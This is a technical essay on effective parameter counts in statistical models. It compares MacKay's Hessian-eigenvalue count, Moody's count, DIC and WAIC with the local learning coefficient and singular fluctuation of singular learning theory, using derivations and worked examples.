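# Hessian-based counts of effective parameters and the local learning coefficient

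## Parameter counts, curvature and the local learning coefficient

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, which training sets so that the function fits a collection of examples. Large networks have billions of parameters, but this number is a poor guide to how complicated the trained function is. Engineers can often delete a good share of a network's parameters with little loss of accuracy, and some parameters can change freely without changing the function at all. Researchers therefore look for an effective number of parameters, which counts only those the network uses.

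Two traditions count a model's effective parameters from the loss near a minimum. The older one uses the curvature of the training loss. MacKay (1992) developed this count in *Bayesian Interpolation* as part of a Bayesian method for fitting models to data, building on a framework by Gull and Skilling. The younger tradition is singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe built from about 1999 using tools from algebraic geometry. Its count depends on how quickly the region of parameters with loss close to the minimum shrinks as the allowed loss decreases. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) turned that idea into a measure for a single trained network in *The Local Learning Coefficient*.

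### The loss and its curvature

For a network that outputs probabilities, the loss on one example is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer. Averaging over n training examples gives the training loss

L_n(w) = −(1/n) Σ log p(y_i | x_i, w),

where w stands for the whole list of d parameters. Squared error is a special case, up to a constant: it is the log loss of a model that predicts the network's output plus Gaussian noise. Averaging over the distribution that produced the examples, instead of over the sample, gives the expected loss L(w). This can never fall below the entropy of the data, and its excess over the entropy is the Kullback–Leibler divergence K(w), a standard measure of how far the model's predictions lie from the truth.

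A minimum w₀ is a parameter setting whose loss is no higher than that of any setting nearby. The slope is zero there, so the second derivatives describe how the loss rises for small steps. The Hessian H is the d × d matrix of those second derivatives. It has d perpendicular eigenvectors, and its eigenvalues h_i are the curvatures along them. Writing u_i for the distance moved along the i-th direction,

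L(w₀ + u) ≈ L(w₀) + ½ Σ h_i u_i².

At a minimum, every h_i is zero or positive. The loss rises steeply in directions where h_i is large. In directions where h_i is zero, the loss is flat to second order, though it may still rise as the fourth or sixth power of the distance.

Many papers on effective parameters use the Fisher information matrix instead. It is the average of ∇log p · (∇log p)ᵀ, with inputs drawn from the data and answers drawn from the model's own predictions, and it measures how sharply those predictions respond when the parameters move. As Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, explains, a small step u changes the predictions by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of about ½ uᵀFu, where F is the Fisher matrix. The correct answers do not enter F at all. They do enter the Hessian, which for squared error is

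H = (1/n) Σ [ JᵀJ − Σ_j (y_j − f_j) ∇²f_j ],

where J holds the first derivatives of the network's outputs f_j. For Gaussian noise of unit variance, the first term is the Fisher matrix on the training inputs. The second carries the residuals y_j − f_j as weights, so it disappears if the network fits every example perfectly. For the expected loss a weaker condition is enough. If some parameter setting reproduces the true distribution (the truth is then "realisable"), the residuals average to zero at every input and the Hessian equals the Fisher matrix there. For a real network on real data the two matrices generally differ, and so may the counts that researchers take from them.

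### The Laplace approximation

Curvature becomes a parameter count by way of Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian starts from a prior φ(w), a probability density over parameters, and asks how probable the model made the data before anyone chose a parameter. That probability is the evidence,

Z_n = ∫ exp(−n L_n(w)) φ(w) dw,

and minus its logarithm is the free energy. A low free energy means that the model, prior included, predicted the data well.

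With many examples the integrand is tiny except close to the best parameters. Suppose there is one minimum w₀ and every h_i is positive. Replacing the loss by its quadratic approximation and the prior by its value at w₀ splits the integral into d separate Gaussian integrals, one for each eigenvector:

∫ exp(−n h_i u_i² / 2) du_i = √(2π / (n h_i)).

Multiplying these together and taking minus the logarithm gives

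−log Z_n ≈ n L_n(w₀) + (d/2) log n + ½ log det H + constant,

since det H is the product of the h_i. The constant collects −(d/2) log 2π and −log φ(w₀). This is the Laplace approximation, and *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022) credits MacKay with first proposing it for choosing between Bayesian neural networks.

As the number of examples n grows, the number of parameters comes to matter more than the curvatures. Each direction contributes ½ log n + ½ log h_i. With a million examples the first term is 6.9, and a hundredfold difference in curvature changes the second by 2.3. More data increase the first term without limit but don't change the second. This is because the plausible parameters along the i-th direction fill an interval of width about 1/√(n h_i), so doubling the data divides that width by √2 whatever the curvature. Levine (2026), in *Math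 for AI safety*, makes the same point in terms of volume. The plausible region has a radius of order n^(−1/2) and so a volume of order n^(−d/2), and minus the logarithm of that volume is (d/2) log n. Dropping the constants leaves n L_n(w₀) + (d/2) log n, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) that Gideon Schwarz published in 1978.

If a single eigenvalue is zero, the derivation fails. One of the Gaussian integrals becomes infinite, log det H becomes minus infinity, and the formula gives the model infinite evidence. The actual integral depends on higher-order terms in the loss, which the Hessian does not include. If the loss does not change at all along the flat direction, only the prior limits the width of the integral, so the factor is the same for every n and the direction adds nothing to the log n term. If the loss rises as u⁴, the integral of exp(−n u⁴) shrinks like n^(−1/4), and the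 direction contributes ¼ log n, half as much as an ordinary parameter. If the loss rises as u⁶, the direction contributes ⅙ log n.

### Regular and singular models

Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, calls a model regular if different parameters always give different distributions and the Fisher matrix is positive definite everywhere, meaning that it has no zero eigenvalue, and singular otherwise. Linear regression with independent inputs is regular. Watanabe's examples of singular models include neural networks, mixtures of Gaussians and hidden Markov models, and he argues that any model with layers or hidden variables is singular.

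A two-parameter network shows why. Suppose it computes f(x) = abx, the true relation is y = x plus unit Gaussian noise, and the inputs have mean square 1. Then K = ½(ab − 1)². The function depends only on the product ab, so the best parameters form the curve ab = 1. At a = b = 1, the Hessian has eigenvalues 2 and 0, with the zero in the direction along the curve. At a = 10, b = 0.1, the eigenvalues are 100.01 and 0. The network computes the same function at both points, but the nonzero curvature is about fifty times larger at the second.

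In networks built from ReLU units, which output the larger of their input and zero, every hidden unit has this redundancy. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive factor and dividing its outgoing weights by the same factor leaves the network's output unchanged. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (Murfet, Wei and colleagues, 2020) uses this to show that the Fisher matrix of a feedforward ReLU network has a zero eigenvalue at every nontrivial setting of the weights. Such networks are therefore normally singular, and using BIC for them is not justified.

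The two-parameter example is a mild case. Near a = b = 1, one could replace a and b with their product s = ab and a second coordinate that has no effect on the model. Discarding the second coordinate leaves a regular model with one parameter. Murfet and colleagues call a minimum minimally singular when it lies on a smooth surface of equally good parameters and the loss is quadratic in every direction off that surface. The Laplace derivation then holds with d replaced by the number of directions off the surface, which is the number of nonzero eigenvalues.

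That repair does not work at every minimum. The online tutorial *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks* gives an example of a loss whose Hessian is entirely zero at the minimum. Counting nonzero eigenvalues would give such a model zero effective parameters, even though moving its parameters away from the minimum raises the loss.

### Measuring dimension by volume

Singular learning theory avoids the Hessian by measuring volume directly. Take a small ball around a minimum w₀ and let V(ε) be the volume of the parameters in it whose expected loss exceeds L(w₀) by less than ε. As ε goes to zero, for an analytic loss (one that equals its power series near each point), this volume follows the law

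V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1),

where c is a positive constant, λ is a positive rational number and m is a whole number. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC), and m is its multiplicity, which is often 1. Algebraic geometers know λ as the real log canonical threshold. Lau and colleagues also read it as a quantity of information. Halving an already small tolerance ε divides the volume by about 2^λ, so pinning down the parameters to the stricter tolerance takes λ more bits.

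For the loss L = w₁² + w₂², the parameters with loss below ε form a disc of radius √ε. Its area is πε, in which ε has exponent 1, so λ = 1. If the two directions have curvatures h₁ and h₂, the region is an ellipse of area 2πε/√(h₁h₂). The curvatures change the constant but not the exponent, as in the Laplace formula. A regular model with d parameters has λ = d/2, so the number to compare with a parameter count is 2λ, which is 2 in this example.

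Now take L = w₁²w₂⁴ on the square where both parameters lie between −1 and 1. The condition L < ε means |w₁| < √ε / w₂². When |w₂| is below ε^(1/4) this bound exceeds 1, so every w₁ in the square qualifies. For larger |w₂| the permitted width shrinks. In the quarter of the square where both parameters are positive, the area is therefore

ε^(1/4) + ∫ √ε / w₂² dw₂ = 2ε^(1/4) − √ε,

with the integral running from ε^(1/4) to 1. All four quarters together have area 8ε^(1/4) − 4√ε. For small ε the first term dominates, so λ = 1/4 and 2λ = 1/2. The difference in size is large. At ε = 0.0001 the disc has an area of 0.0003, while the second loss has 0.76 of the square's total area of 4 below the same threshold. The Hessian of w₁²w₂⁴ at the origin is zero in every entry.

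The logarithm in the volume law appears when flat sets of equal weight cross, as in Levine's example L = a²b², whose zeros are the two axes. The region where L < ε has area of order ε^(1/2) log(1/ε), so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. Apart from a factor of ½, L is the loss of the network abx when the true relation is y = 0 plus noise. The same architecture has different singularities for different true relations, so a learning coefficient, unlike a parameter count, can depend on the data.

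The exponent λ also does not depend on how the model is parameterized. A smooth, invertible change of parameters stretches small volumes by factors that lie between two positive constants, so it can change c but not λ. Such a change can alter the Hessian's eigenvalues, as the example of the points (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) showed.

### From volume to free energy

The volume law leads back to the evidence in a few lines. Ignore the difference between training loss and expected loss for a moment, and sort the parameters near w₀ by their excess loss ε. Those with excess close to ε occupy a volume proportional to ε^(λ−1) dε when m = 1. The integral that defines the evidence becomes, up to a constant,

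exp(−n L(w₀)) ∫ exp(−nε) ε^(λ−1) dε,

and the integral is proportional to n^(−λ). Minus the logarithm gives n L(w₀) + λ log n. Watanabe proved the full version, in which the training loss fluctuates with the sample:

−log Z_n = n L_n(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a term that stays bounded in probability.

λ replaces the d/2 in the Laplace formula. Restricting the integral to a neighbourhood of one minimum gives the same expansion with that minimum's own λ, provided no equally good parameter nearby has a smaller λ. For realisable truths, λ is at most d/2. 2λ need not be an integer, but Murfet and colleagues argue that it is the only geometrically meaningful count of the effective parameters near a point.

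The theorem requires the loss to be analytic, which a ReLU network's need not be. It also requires the variance of the log-likelihood ratio between the best parameters and others to stay within a constant multiple of its mean. The second condition holds whenever the true distribution is realisable, but Lau and colleagues concede that nobody knows how reasonable it is for real data.

λ also determines the expected excess test loss when one averages the model's predictions over all plausible parameters. To leading order, this excess is λ/n, compared with d/(2n) for a regular model. Murfet and colleagues used this relation to test the Laplace approximation on small networks with three inputs and three outputs. They froze the early layers, made approximate Bayesian predictions over the remaining layers, and fitted the slope of test error against 1/n. Sampling from the plausible parameters gave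 slopes below 10. The Laplace approximation gave no finite slope over the last two layers, where the model is singular. Over the last layer alone, where they had expected the approximation to be sound, it still gave slopes between about 1,100 and 2,200. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the Laplace approximation predicted poorly in these networks, but weaker evidence that singularity was the reason.

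### Estimating the coefficient

Finding λ by hand means transforming the loss into a product of powers, which is hard even for small models. Drton, Gross and colleagues (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory for Factor Analysis*, needed algebraic methods to get exact formulas for one classical family. For a trained network the practical route is sampling. Lau and colleagues draw parameters w from the distribution proportional to

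exp( −nβ L_n(w) − (g/2) ‖w − w₀‖² ), with β = 1/log n,

where w₀ is now the trained parameter, and then compute

λ̂ = nβ [ average of L_n(w) over the samples − L_n(w₀) ].

The estimate is the average rise in loss over the sampled parameters, multiplied by nβ. If we ignore the pull, this excess loss ε has density proportional to ε^(λ−1) exp(−nβε). The mean of that distribution is λ/(nβ), so multiplying by nβ gives λ. For an ordinary quadratic bowl in d dimensions, each direction contributes 1/2, so λ is d/2.

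The number β is an inverse temperature, and smaller values let the samples move further from the best fit. Watanabe showed that at β = 1/log n the average of n L_n matches the free energy to leading order, so it exceeds n L_n(w₀) by about λ log n. The random error in that average grows only like √(log n), so it slowly shrinks relative to λ log n as n increases.

The second term in the exponent is a Gaussian pull towards w₀ with strength g. Without it, the samples could drift to another minimum, and the estimate would no longer be local. The pull replaces the sharp boundary of the small ball in the definition. Lau and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that this substitution leaves the coefficient unchanged under suitable conditions on g. They draw the samples with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent on small batches of data with added Gaussian noise, so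 each sample takes about as much computation as one training step.

### The question

MacKay's count of effective parameters can be compared with the local learning coefficient λ at the same minimum. The count is the sum of h_i/(h_i + z) over the Hessian eigenvalues h_i, where z is a cutoff curvature. Each nonzero eigenvalue contributes less than 1, so the count never exceeds the Hessian rank r, the number of nonzero eigenvalues. *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (Muta and Imaizumi, 2026) proves that r never exceeds 2λ at a local minimum of an analytic expected loss. On the curve ab = 1, the rank and 2λ are both 1. For w₁²w₂⁴ at the origin, the rank is 0 but 2λ is 1/2, because the second derivatives are all zero there and don't reflect the higher powers.

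The learning coefficient also has a shortcoming. It describes the limit of vanishing ε, in which a direction with a curvature of one trillionth counts as much as a steep one. Yet even with a billion examples, the plausible parameters along that direction would span an interval about 30 units wide, so the data would hardly have determined the parameter there. When does a count based on the Hessian's eigenvalues equal 2λ, and what does each quantity miss?

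## MacKay's count of well-determined parameters

A flexible enough network can pass through every data point, noise included, and then predict badly between the points. The standard remedy, weight decay, adds a penalty on large parameters to the training loss. People usually choose the penalty's strength by training at several strengths and keeping the one that gives the smallest error on a held-back validation set. This leaves less data for training, gives a noisy answer, and becomes impractical when there are many such settings to choose.

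MacKay showed in 1992 how to set the strength of the penalty and the noise level from the training data alone. The effective number of parameters arises in that calculation. He followed a derivation that Stephen Gull had published in 1989 for image reconstruction. A companion paper, *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks*, applied the method to neural networks.

### Deriving the count

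Let E_D be half the sum of squared differences between the data and the model's outputs, and let E_W = ½ Σ w_i². Training with weight decay minimises

βE_D + αE_W.

If the noise is Gaussian with variance 1/β, then exp(−βE_D) is proportional to the probability of the data given the parameters. If the prior on each parameter is Gaussian with mean 0 and precision α (variance 1/α), then exp(−αE_W) is proportional to the prior. Weight decay therefore finds the most probable parameters, ŵ. Up to an additive constant, βE_D is n times the average log loss L_n, so the curvatures of βE_D are n h_i.

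Each choice of α and β gives the data some probability, which is the evidence for that choice. Suppose the loss is exactly quadratic, as it is for any model that is linear in its parameters. The evidence is again a product of Gaussian integrals, as in the Laplace approximation, but the prior now adds α to the curvature in every direction:

log Z = −βE_D(ŵ) − αE_W(ŵ) − ½ Σ log(n h_i + α) + (d/2) log α + (n/2) log β + constant.

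A zero eigenvalue no longer makes the formula infinite, because the prior still limits the width of that integral.

Now maximise over α. Changing α also moves ŵ, but ŵ minimises βE_D + αE_W, so a small move has no first-order effect on the first two terms. Setting the derivative to zero gives

−E_W − ½ Σ 1/(n h_i + α) + d/(2α) = 0.

Multiplying by 2α and writing d as a sum of d ones turns this into

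2αE_W = Σ [1 − α/(n h_i + α)] = Σ h_i/(h_i + α/n).

The right-hand side is N_eff(z), with the cutoff z equal to α/n. The same steps for β, which multiplies every n h_i, give the second condition:

2βE_D = n − N_eff.

Each condition estimates a variance. The first estimates the prior variance 1/α as Σ ŵ_i² divided by N_eff, rather than by the total number of parameters d. The second estimates the noise variance 1/β as the sum of squared residuals divided by n − N_eff, which generalises the n − 1 used to estimate a variance after fitting a mean. Older rules for noisy interpolation divided by n or by n − d. MacKay's divisor lies between these because each parameter determined by the data also fits about one unit of noise, while a parameter held in place by the prior does not.

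One guesses α and β, trains the network, computes N_eff, updates both constants and repeats. Besides training, each round requires computing the trace of the inverse of a d × d matrix, which was manageable for MacKay's networks of a few hundred parameters. *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (Antorán Cabiscol, 2024) uses sampling to extend the framework to an image classifier with 25 million parameters.

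The sum applies when the prior is equally wide in every direction. Otherwise, MacKay first rescales the axes to make it so, then takes the eigenvalues in the rescaled coordinates. The count therefore depends on the prior's shape as well as its overall width.

### Directions fixed by the data and by the prior

When h_i is much larger than z, the data determine the parameter along that direction, and its term in the sum is close to 1. When h_i is much smaller than z, the data have little effect, so the parameter stays near the prior's mean of zero and the term is close to 0. *Quantified Maximum Entropy MemSys5 Users' Manual* (Gull and Skilling, 1999) calls the same sum the number of "good" measurements.

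If the best fit without weight decay has coordinate u_i along the i-th eigenvector, the fit with weight decay has coordinate u_i h_i/(h_i + z). A term h_i/(h_i + z) of 0.5 therefore means that the parameter moves halfway from zero to the value that best fits the data. The term is also the fraction by which the data reduce the variance of plausible values along that direction, from 1/α to 1/(n h_i + α).

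MacKay relates this narrowing to Occam's razor, the principle that one should not prefer a needlessly complex model. He writes the evidence as the probability of the data at the best parameters multiplied by an "Occam factor". For a single parameter with a flat prior, the Occam factor is the width of the plausible range after the data divided by its width before. A model pays a heavy penalty if it allowed a wide range of parameters and only a narrow part of that range fits. With the Gaussian prior, the widths contribute

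½ Σ log(1 + n h_i/α)

to minus the log evidence. A direction whose curvature is 99 times the cutoff adds 0.99 to the count and 2.3 to this penalty. At 9,999 times the cutoff, it adds 0.9999 to the count and 4.6 to the penalty. So the count levels off once the data have determined a parameter, but the penalty keeps growing as they determine it more precisely.

An example in MacKay's *Hyperparameters* shows why the update for α must use N_eff and not d. Four objects have an unknown property, and measurements with noise of standard deviation 1 give 3.2, −3.2, 2.8 and −2.8. The update rule converges to α = 0.124. Each object then contributes 1/1.124 to the count, so N_eff is about 3.56, and the estimates are about ±2.8 and ±2.5. Adding four unmeasured objects doesn't change the count, α or the four estimates, because the new objects have zero curvature.

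A rival method averages over α first and then finds the most probable parameters. With a flat prior on log α, this amounts to replacing N_eff by d in the update. With all eight objects and MacKay's bounded prior, it behaves as if α were 79.2. It shrinks the estimate for the object measured at 3.2 to 0.04, with an error bar of only 0.11. This happens because the four parameters about which there is no information badly distort the estimates of the other four.

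### A basin with five curvatures

Suppose a model has five parameters, a quadratic loss with curvatures 10, 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, and a prior precision α of 1. The cutoff is 0.01 with 100 examples and 0.0001 with 10,000.

| Curvature h_i | Term at n = 100 | Term at n = 10,000 | Limit of large n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.990 | 1.000 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.909 | 0.999 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.500 | 0.990 | 1 |
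| 0.001 | 0.091 | 0.909 | 1 |
| N_eff | 3.49 | 4.90 | 5 |

The loss is the same in every column. In the fifth direction, the standard deviation falls from 1 to only 0.95 with 100 examples, but to 0.30 with 10,000. A narrower prior has the opposite effect to more data on the cutoff and the count. Raising α to 100 at n = 10,000 brings the cutoff back to 0.01 and the count back to 3.49.

For this basin, 2λ is 5 for every n and every prior precision, because all five curvatures are positive. MacKay's count agrees with 2λ here only in the limit.

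Half the count is nevertheless the finite-n counterpart of λ. If the curvatures and α stay fixed, differentiating the penalty ½ Σ log(1 + n h_i/α) with respect to log n gives exactly N_eff/2. Between 100 and 10,000 examples the penalty in this example rises by 9.97, while λ log n rises by 11.51. MacKay, in *Bayesian Model Comparison and Backprop Nets*, gives a related formula. If α satisfies its update rule and the significant values of n h_i are around nα/N_eff, minus the log evidence grows like

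βE_D + ½ [N_eff log(n/N_eff) + N_eff].

Here N_eff/2 multiplies log n, as λ does in Watanabe's expansion.

A sixth direction with zero curvature at the minimum would add nothing to the count, however the loss behaved farther away. If the loss rose as the fourth power of distance along that direction, 2λ would be 5.5, but the count at the minimum could not exceed 5, even with more data.

### How well the evidence predicted test error

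MacKay first tried the method on curve fitting, where the Gaussian integrals are exact. One data set had 37 points from a jagged curve, and one of the models was a sum of 60 identical, evenly spaced bumps. This model's Hessian has rank at most 37, so at least 23 of the 60 directions add nothing to the count.

The evidence peaked at α = 2.5, with an error range from 1.3 to 5.0. Two separate test sets, each more than twice the size of the training set, had their lowest errors at values of α on either side of this peak, and those values were further apart than the whole error range. This is good support for setting α by the evidence, although MacKay held the noise level at its true value in these demonstrations, so they did not test the update for β.

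The same experiments show that the raw number of parameters can matter little. Adding more bumps beyond about 50 brought no growing penalty because, unlike extra polynomial terms, the extra bumps did not let the model fit any new kind of curve. MacKay generated another, smoother data set from a three-coefficient function that was not a polynomial. Among polynomials, the evidence for this data set peaked at 11 coefficients, but it was more than a million times higher for the correct family than for any alternative.

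MacKay trained neural networks to predict the hand position of a simulated two-link robot arm from its two joint angles. The training set had 200 examples, with noise of standard deviation 0.05 in the outputs. His conference paper also reports on a hundred networks of varying complexity trained on one interpolation problem. The networks with the lowest training error were not those with the lowest test error. The evidence was a much better predictor of test error, and MacKay called the correlation between the two "extremely good".

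That result depended on the prior, and the correlation was much poorer when MacKay made all the weights decay at the same rate. A single rate is hard to justify in a network with one hidden layer, because the scale of the first-layer weights depends on the units in which the inputs are measured, while the scale of the second-layer weights depends on those of the outputs. For example, measuring the inputs in centimetres instead of metres changes only the first-layer weights. MacKay therefore gave each class of weights its own α, with its own count of well-determined parameters and its own update rule.

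MacKay regarded the poor correlation as useful because it had revealed a bad prior, but he needed test error to notice the problem. The evidence could set α once the prior had a suitable form, but held-out data still helped to show whether it did.

Much the same happened in a 1993 competition to predict a building's energy use, which MacKay won. His networks had between four and eight hidden units and a separate α for each input, so that training could suppress irrelevant inputs. On one part of the competition he optimised 28 of these constants at once in every network, which he could hardly have done with a validation set. But *Bayesian Non-Linear Modeling for the Prediction Competition* reports that computing the evidence "proved problematic", and he ranked the finished networks by validation error instead.

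He also continued training the best networks with only three values of α. For most of them, validation error rose by 5% to 30%. On the competition's test data the differences were smaller, and for one of the three targets, heating water, the networks with three values did slightly better. The update rules had worked well for setting weight decay during training, but the evidence for whole networks was less dependable.

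### Limits of the Gaussian approximation

A network's loss is not quadratic, so MacKay used its curvature at ŵ. Changing α moves ŵ and so changes this curvature, but the update rule does not account for that. The loss also has many minima, and MacKay treated each one separately, with its own Gaussian and its own α.

Some of these minima are copies of each other. Swapping two hidden units leaves the network's function unchanged, as does reversing the sign of every weight into and out of a unit whose response is an odd function, such as tanh. A network with 12 such units has 12! × 2¹² equivalent versions of a typical solution, or about two trillion. MacKay corrects for this by multiplying the evidence by the number of copies, which here adds about 28 to its logarithm. The copies all have the same eigenvalues, so N_eff is unchanged, and the correction does not grow with n. The correction assumes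 that the copies are separate peaks. If two hidden units have nearly the same weights, the peak and its swapped copy overlap, and multiplying counts some of the same parameter values twice.

Barber and Bishop, in *Bayesian Model Comparison by Monte Carlo Chaining*, tested the Gaussian approximation on MacKay's robot arm training data. They computed the evidence by sampling, moving from the prior to the posterior (the distribution over parameters given the data) through a chain of intermediate distributions. This took 48 hours for a network with 24 hidden units. Under the Gaussian approximation, the evidence peaked at around 12 hidden units. With sampling, neither the evidence nor the accuracy of the predictions fell as they added units. Barber and Bishop concluded that the Gaussian approximation becomes less accurate as the network grows.

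The comparison is not perfectly clean, because the two methods set α differently. Still, the fall in evidence beyond 12 units seems to come from the approximation and not from the larger networks themselves. Networks trained with the Gaussian method also had their lowest test error at around 12 units, so the approximate evidence was a good guide to network size for that method.

MacKay expected the Gaussian approximation to improve with more data, on account of the central limit theorem. For a regular model it does, but a singular model can behave differently. Take the network f(x) = abx from the previous section, whose expected loss is ½(ab − 1)². With weight decay, training minimises

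½(ab − 1)² + (z/2)(a² + b²),

and for small z one solution is a = b = √(1 − z). At this point the Hessian of the loss has eigenvalues 2 − 3z and z. The first adds almost 1 to the count, but the second adds z/(z + z), which is exactly ½ however small z becomes. So the count approaches 1.5 as the data increase, while 2λ is 1.

The extra half comes from the residuals. Weight decay leaves ab slightly below 1, so the network does not fit the true relation exactly. The residual term of the Hessian then adds a small curvature along a direction that would otherwise be flat. This curvature shrinks at the same rate as the cutoff, so it never becomes negligible relative to it. The Fisher matrix, which lacks the residual term, has eigenvalues 2(1 − z) and 0 at the same point, and a count based on them approaches 1.

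## Moody's count and the gap between training and test error

MacKay's count acts as a penalty in the evidence, where half of it multiplies log n. Statisticians also use an effective number of parameters to predict how much larger a model's error will be on new data than on its training data. Moody (1991), in *The Effective Number of Parameters*, defined a count for this purpose that covers nonlinear models such as neural networks. For squared error averaged over n examples with noise variance σ², he found that, approximately,

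expected test error = expected training error + 2σ² p_eff / n.

For linear regression without weight decay, p_eff is the number of parameters d, and the formula is the classical one behind Akaike's information criterion (AIC). In linear models with weight decay, p_eff equals MacKay's count. In singular models, the effective number of parameters in the evidence penalty generally differs from the one that predicts the gap between training and test error.

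### Where the gap comes from

Moody's test set has the same inputs as the training set but fresh noise in the answers. Write y_i for a training answer and ŷ_i for the model's fitted value at that input. Expanding both squared errors and taking averages cancels everything except

gap = (2/n) Σ cov(y_i, ŷ_i).

The training error is too low because each fitted value partly follows the noise in its own answer.

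In a linear model, weight decay gives fitted values ŷ = Sy, where

S = X(XᵀX + (α/β)I)⁻¹Xᵀ

and X holds the inputs, one row per example. The covariance of y_i and ŷ_i is then σ²S_ii, so p_eff is the trace of S. If s_i are the eigenvalues of XᵀX, that trace is the sum of s_i/(s_i + α/β). The curvatures of the average log loss are h_i = βs_i/n, so

p_eff = Σ h_i/(h_i + α/n) = N_eff(z).

For a nonlinear model trained on squared error with weight decay, Moody's expression becomes, in the notation used here,

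p_eff = tr[F(H + zI)⁻¹].

H is the Hessian of the training loss, and F is the Fisher matrix on the training inputs. MacKay's count uses H in place of F. The two counts differ when the residual term of the Hessian matters, as it did for the network f(x) = abx with weight decay, where MacKay's count approached 1.5. Moody's expression gives 2(1 − z)/(2 − 2z) = 1 for the steep direction and 0/(2z) = 0 for the other direction, so the total is exactly 1.

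Moody tested the formula on a sum of three sigmoids (smooth step functions), fitted to 50 noisy points from a function of the same form. He measured the average gap over ten training sets and solved for the count it implied. His full expression matched that count within experimental error at every strength of weight decay. The simple eigenvalue sum, which treats the network as linear, matched it only when weight decay was very strong. The experiment was small, but it suggests that even a three-unit network can be too nonlinear for the ridge formula.

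### Counts from posterior samples

Later Bayesian counts use samples from the posterior instead of the curvature at one point. David Spiegelhalter and colleagues introduced one in 2002 as part of the deviance information criterion (DIC):

p_DIC = 2 Σ [ log p(y_i | w̄) − average of log p(y_i | w) ],

where w̄ is the posterior mean of the parameters and the average runs over posterior samples w. If the loss is quadratic, the posterior variances 1/(n h_i + α) make the total loss of a typical sample exceed that of w̄ by ½ Σ n h_i/(n h_i + α), so p_DIC is again N_eff(z).

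In a singular model, the posterior mean can be a bad parameter setting. The network abx fits the relation y = x equally well with a = b = 1 and with a = b = −1. Under a symmetric prior, the posterior mean is a = b = 0, where the network outputs zero for every input.

Watanabe's widely applicable information criterion (WAIC) avoids the posterior mean. Its count is

p_WAIC = Σ Var[ log p(y_i | w) ],

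the posterior variance of each example's log probability, added up over the training set. WAIC itself is the training loss of the posterior-averaged predictions plus p_WAIC/n. For a linear model with the correct noise variance and many more examples than parameters, this count is also close to N_eff(z).

As n grows, the expected p_WAIC approaches 2ν, where ν is the singular fluctuation. In *Singular Fluctuation as Specific Heat in Bayesian Learning*, Plummer (2025) correctly concludes that p_WAIC therefore estimates a fluctuation and not a dimension. But he also wrongly equates the sum of the variances of each data point's log probability with the variance of the total log probability. These differ even for regular models, where the sum tends to d and the variance of the total tends to d/2.

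### Two coefficients for two purposes

Watanabe (2010), in *Asymptotic Equivalence of Bayes Cross Validation and Widely Applicable Information Criterion*, gives the errors of Bayesian prediction in terms of λ and ν. Measured from the loss of the best parameters, and to leading order in 1/n, they are

- expected test loss: λ/n, as before
- expected training loss: (λ − 2ν)/n
- gap between them: 2ν/n.

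A Bayesian gives the next example probability Z_{n+1}/Z_n, so the expected log loss on that example is the increase in expected free energy from n to n + 1 examples. The evidence penalty λ log n increases by about λ/n, so the same coefficient λ appears in the Bayesian test loss. The training loss depends on both λ and ν.

In a regular model that can reproduce the true distribution, 2λ = 2ν = d. The training loss is then as far below the best parameters' loss as the test loss is above it. For regression, *A Limit Theorem in Singular Regression Problem* (Watanabe, 2009) found a gap of 2νσ²/n between training and test error, measured as half the squared error. This has the same form as Moody's formula, with 2ν in place of p_eff.

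The coefficients λ and ν can differ even in a regular model if the model is wrong. *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics* (Watanabe, 2024) gives 2ν in this case as tr(CH⁻¹), where H is the Hessian of the expected loss and C is the average outer product of the per-example gradients, both at the best parameters. But 2λ is still d. Suppose a linear regression assumes a noise variance of 1 but the real variance is 4. Then C = 4H, so 2ν = 4d. Moody's count stays at d because his formula has the noise variance as a separate factor.

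### Three networks with one parameter

Suppose inputs have mean square 1 and the true relation is y = 0 plus unit Gaussian noise. The networks wx, w²x and w³x then all have their best parameter at w = 0, with excess losses of ½w², ½w⁴ and ½w⁶. The volume law gives λ = 1/2, 1/4 and 1/6, respectively.

To find ν for w²x, let s = √n w². For large n the posterior density of s is proportional to

s^(−1/2) exp(−s²/2 + sξ), for s > 0,

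where ξ is a standard normal variable that depends on the noise in the training set. The posterior variance of s, averaged over ξ, is 2ν. For w³x one sets s = √n w³ instead, so s can be negative and the power in front becomes |s|^(−2/3). *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026) computes ν ≈ 0.173 for a direction in which the loss rises as the fourth power and ν ≈ 0.278 for the sixth power.

| Network | Hessian rank at w = 0 | 2λ | 2ν |
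|---|---|---|---|
| wx | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| w²x | 0 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| w³x | 0 | 0.33 | 0.56 |

The singular network w²x is more complex than w³x when measured by 2λ, but less complex when measured by 2ν. Using the Bayesian gap to estimate 2λ would give a value about 30% too low for w²x and 67% too high for w³x. If a Hessian count predicts this gap well, that is therefore evidence that it tracks ν. Showing that it also tracks λ would require comparing it with the marginal likelihood, Bayesian test loss or λ itself.

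These values of ν apply to a direction considered on its own. In the trained networks that *Measuring Dead Directions* examined, ν was lower because changes along such a direction overlapped with changes the active units could already produce.

### How far apart they are in larger models

λ and ν can be equal even in singular models. Yamada and Watanabe (2011), in *Statistical Learning Theory of Quasi-Regular Cases*, proved that they are equal when the excess loss is within constant factors of a sum of squared products of parameters and no parameter appears in more than one product. One of their examples is the network ax² + b tanh(cx) when the true function is zero, where the products are a and bc. The network has three parameters, but 2λ = 2ν = 2. The Hessian rank at the origin is 1, because (bc)² is of fourth order.

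If ax replaces ax², the condition no longer holds. For small c, b tanh(cx) is also nearly linear, and the excess loss behaves like (a + bc)² + b²c⁶, which gives 2λ = 4/3.

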